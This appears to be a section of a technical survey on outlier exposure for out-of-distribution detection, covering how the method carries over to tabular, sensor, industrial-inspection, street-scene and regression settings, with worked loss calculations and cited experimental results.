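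Changing a molecule within the rules of chemistry produces a plausible molecule, but it may be unclear whether the new molecule is outside the distribution. Methanol differs from ethanol by one carbon and two hydrogen atoms. A model of boiling points might be accurate for both, while a model of toxicity trained only on ethanol and similar alcohols might be dangerously wrong about methanol. Deciding which molecules belong in the outlier set can therefore require measurements.

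A graph neural network computes a node's representation partly from the node's neighbours. In a network of people or documents, connecting an artificial outlier to ordinary nodes therefore changes their representations, whereas adding a photograph to an outlier set leaves the ID photographs unchanged. A builder could instead create outliers among the representations, but those methods are vulnerable to feature collapse on graphs too.

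Tabular data has no obvious pool of outliers to draw from. An image classifier can take almost any photograph after resizing, but a model trained on house sales can't take rows from a table of loan applicants, because the columns differ. Adding noise to real rows is a poor substitute. If a column contains 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, noise turns a 1 into something like 0.93, and the network can recognise outliers just by the fractions.

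Shuffling each column separately avoids impossible values because it only recombines real ones, for example into a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. However, it can contaminate the outlier set with rows that are indistinguishable from ID data. Suppose a table has two columns, each of which is "high" in half the rows and "low" in the other half, and the columns agree in 90% of the rows. After shuffling, they still agree in about half the rows, and those rows look like ID data. With equal numbers of ID rows and outliers, an ideal discriminator assigns a row whose columns agree only a 64% probability of being ID, and a row whose columns disagree a 17% probability. If the columns were unrelated, shuffling would produce only ID data. Shuffling also never produces a value outside the range of the training data, so it leaves the region beyond that range uncovered.

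Whether a change turns a sensor recording into an outlier depends on what the sensor measures, and can't be judged from the size of the change. Playing a heart recording 10% faster raises the pulse from 70 to 77 beats per minute, which is unremarkable. Playing it at double speed raises the pulse to 140, which could come from illness or climbing stairs. Most users would want the model to tolerate a faint hum from the mains supply.

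Unrelated recordings can serve as an outlier pool, as they did in the earlier experiments on time series and city noise, but recordings of actual faults are scarce. A detector trained on unrelated recordings may learn to reject other kinds of sound without learning to recognize a worn bearing.

### Industrial inspection

The same problem occurs with photographs of manufactured products, even though they are images. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) first tested detectors on ordinary photographs, using a single ImageNet class as each detector's ID data and random photographs of other things as its outliers. 256 outliers were enough to beat the best earlier methods, and with all the available outliers an ordinary binary classifier reached an average AUROC of 97.7%.

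MVTec-AD is a dataset of images of products such as screws, bottles and carpets, some of which have defects. A binary classifier trained with random photographs as outliers had an AUROC of 66% on this dataset, while the best methods in the literature reach about 99%. Adding more photographs made almost no difference. Cats look so unlike screws that a detector can reject every photograph of a cat and still accept a scratched screw. Many of the best methods for this dataset train on artificial defects or use a pretrained network.

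These tasks have no classes, so the confidence loss has no class probabilities to flatten. Besides the binary classifier, Liznerski and colleagues used a *hypersphere classifier*, which turns an input into a vector $\phi(x)$ and uses its squared length as the outlier score. In its basic form, the loss is

$$L(x) = \begin{cases} \|\phi(x)\|^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is ID} \\ -\log\big(1 - e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is an outlier} \end{cases}$$

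An outlier has a loss of 1.51 if its vector has length 0.5 and 0.02 if it has length 2, so training pushes the vector outwards. An ID example has a loss of 0.25 at length 0.5 and 4 at length 2, so training pulls its vector towards zero. The detector accepts vectors inside a ball, which has a closed boundary, whereas a binary classifier accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary. The closed boundary doesn't prevent feature collapse, because the network can still map an unfamiliar input into the ball.

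The hypersphere classifier reached about 70% on the products, slightly better than the binary classifier. On ordinary photographs, it did better only when there were very few outliers (fewer than about 32 for ImageNet). A closed region seems to help most when the outlier set is small or uninformative, but it fell far short of making up for the lack of realistic defects.

In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) suggest that so few outliers suffice for ordinary photographs because each photograph contains many informative features at different scales, from fine textures to whole objects. To test this, they blurred 64 training outliers, which removes the fine detail. Detection got worse quickly, even with slight blurring.

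The network may simply have learned to recognise the blur, which would also explain the experiment's result. But the suggestion is plausible, and if it is right, the network may learn much less from each outlier in other kinds of data. A table row with ten numbers, for example, has no fine textures or whole objects. In Liznerski and colleagues' experiments on small greyscale images of digits and clothing, the binary classifier did need many outliers to perform well.

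### Street scenes

Unlike image classifiers, object detectors fail by treating anything they don't recognise as background. If a detector draws no box around a mattress on the road, there is no detection to give an outlier score.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, measured how often detectors miss unfamiliar objects. They used VOS, which creates outliers among the representations of boxes, to train a detector on street scenes. In test pictures, it found 16 of the 557 road obstacles. VOS had done well in its original experiments, but those tested how the detector scored the boxes it drew, not whether it drew boxes around unfamiliar objects.

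Their own method, SynOE-OD, puts outliers into the pictures:

1. ChatGPT lists 90 objects that would be unusual in a street, such as a penguin, a sofa or a piece of styrofoam.
2. Stable Diffusion replaces a car or other object, or an empty patch of road, with one of these.
3. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description, checks the result and draws a tight box around the new object.
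4. The detector trains on the pictures with an extra class for outliers.

This detector found 474 of the 557 obstacles, with 471 false alarms. Ilyas and colleagues' main measure is average precision (AP), which is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box meets a threshold, which ranges from 50% to 95%. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

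The quality of the boxes mattered far more than the number of outliers. Using a quarter of the outliers instead of all of them lowered AP on the road obstacles from 48.7% to 46.4%. AP fell from 46.9% to 1.3% when Ilyas and colleagues kept the boxes of the replaced objects instead of drawing tight ones.

The fall is that large partly because of how detections are scored. Suppose a penguin 40 pixels wide and 80 high replaces a car whose box is 100 by 80. The two boxes overlap by only 40%, so a detector that reproduced the car's box perfectly would get no credit, even though it might have detected the penguin. An oversized box could still be useful to a vehicle that only needs to brake.

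Wrong and missing labels also lowered average precision (AP). In 1,307 of the 9,952 places where Stable Diffusion was supposed to replace a car, it drew another car. Labelling these cars as outliers contaminated the training set, and correcting the labels raised AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Leaving 2,741 outliers in the pictures unlabelled lowered AP on a set of unusual scenes from 26.0% to 20.0%, because the detector learned to treat those objects as background.

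The choice of objects mattered less. Twenty of the 90 also appeared in the test pictures, but removing them from the training set lowered AP on the road obstacles only from 48.7% to 47.2%. Removing twenty others lowered it to 48.3%. The detector could therefore find objects it hadn't trained on, at least on roads much like those in the training pictures.

As with SynOOD, much of the knowledge comes from pretrained models. Grounding DINO had an AP of 48.3% on the road obstacles with no extra training, about the same as the smaller detector that learned from its boxes. Training Grounding DINO on the outliers raised this to 54.3%. But the method lowered the smaller detector's average AP on the familiar classes from 40.8% to 38.8%, with the largest losses for rare classes such as bicycles and trailers.

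Ilyas and colleagues also had to decide which objects counted as familiar. They left out traffic cones and barriers because one of the test sets treats them as anomalies, although a carmaker would presumably want its cars to recognise traffic cones.

### Regression

A regression model predicts a number, such as the price of a house. It has no class probabilities to make uniform, and a uniform distribution over all possible numbers doesn't exist. The builder could train a separate discriminator between ID data and outliers, which works whatever the model predicts, or make the model's predictions less certain on outliers.

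Hafner and colleagues' Noise Contrastive Priors take the second approach by widening the network's predictions for noisy training inputs. In a simple version, the network predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. For a noisy copy $\tilde{x}$ of an input whose correct output is $y$, the target is a normal distribution with mean $y$ and a large standard deviation $\sigma_y$. The outlier loss is the KL divergence from the target to the prediction:

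$$L_{out} = \log\frac{s(\tilde{x})}{\sigma_y} + \frac{\sigma_y^2 + (y - \mu(\tilde{x}))^2}{2\,s(\tilde{x})^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose a house sold for \$300,000 and $\sigma_y$ is \$100,000. If the network predicts \$300,000 for the noisy copy with a standard deviation of \$20,000, the loss is 10.4. The loss is zero if the standard deviation is \$100,000 and 0.3 if it is \$200,000. Training therefore penalises overconfidence much more than excessive caution.

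The builder has to choose the width of the target and the amount of noise. A house with one more square metre of floor area is still ordinary, and training on it as an outlier would make the model unsure about ordinary houses. Adding one bathroom is a larger change, and adding a thousand produces a house unlike any that exists. Rescaling every column to the same spread helps, but it doesn't determine how far a house must be from the others before its price becomes unpredictable.

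A wide prediction also doesn't always mean that the input is unfamiliar. Prices may vary a great deal among well-documented luxury homes. Deep Evidential Regression aims to separate this kind of noise from the model's ignorance, and its designers present it as needing no outliers in training. Instead of a mean and a standard deviation, the network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the two kinds of variance are

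$$\text{noise} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{ignorance} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

Later critics pointed out that the training data can't determine how to divide the variance between the two. The main term of the loss depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha = 2$, all three rows of this table therefore fit the data equally well:

| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Noise | Ignorance |
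|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The loss has a second term, $|y - \gamma|(2\nu + \alpha)$, which breaks the tie. But this term always pushes $\nu$ as low as possible, which attributes as much of the variance as possible to ignorance. It also depends on the model's error on its training data, not on an input's distance from those data. Neither term constrains the output for inputs outside the training distribution, where it again depends on how the network extrapolates.

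Davies and colleagues found a related problem in evidential deep learning, the version of this idea for classifiers. They trained 90 networks on handwritten digits and compared the networks' uncertainty for each digit with their accuracy on it. The correlation was −0.998, so uncertainty closely tracked errors on familiar digits. For a Prior Network, which trains on real outliers, the correlation was −0.40.

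For film reviews, a simple classifier could tell positive reviews from negative ones from the uncertainty value alone with 94% accuracy, as well as the network itself. With the Prior Network, this fell to 55%, close to guessing. A measure of unfamiliarity shouldn't depend on whether the reviewer liked the film. Davies and colleagues attribute the difference to the outliers in training. They didn't test how well either method detects unfamiliar inputs, and their experiments don't include regression, but the results are a reason to doubt that an evidential model can do without outliers.

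### Does any method carry over unchanged?

Each application violates a different assumption of the methods designed for images. In text and graphs, a small numerical change to an input may not produce a valid input. Tables usually have no outside pool of data in the right format, and for sensor recordings the pool rarely includes the relevant faults. In industrial inspection, the available pool is too far from the in-distribution data to produce a tight boundary. In street scenes, the model does not compute a representation of every object. Regression has no uniform output to use as a training target for outliers.

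OE has worked across the widest range of uses, with good results on photographs and in text classifiers and language models. But Hendrycks and colleagues changed the outliers each time, doubled the weight of the outlier loss for text, and used different losses for classifiers and for models that estimate the probability of an image. A reject class has also worked in several settings, including Thulasidasan and colleagues' experiments on images and text, Abbas and colleagues' text classifiers, and the street-scene detector. The outliers for the last two came from prompts written for the task, and the street scenes also needed carefully drawn boxes.

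Methods that stayed closer to their original form did less well. VOS missed nearly all the road obstacles, and random photographs were of little use for finding defects. CLIP had an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 when given only the name of the ID class, but only 59.0% on handwritten digits. The general objective of training on outliers carries over to many applications, but none of these experiments shows a single combination of outlier source, preprocessing and loss working unchanged across them.
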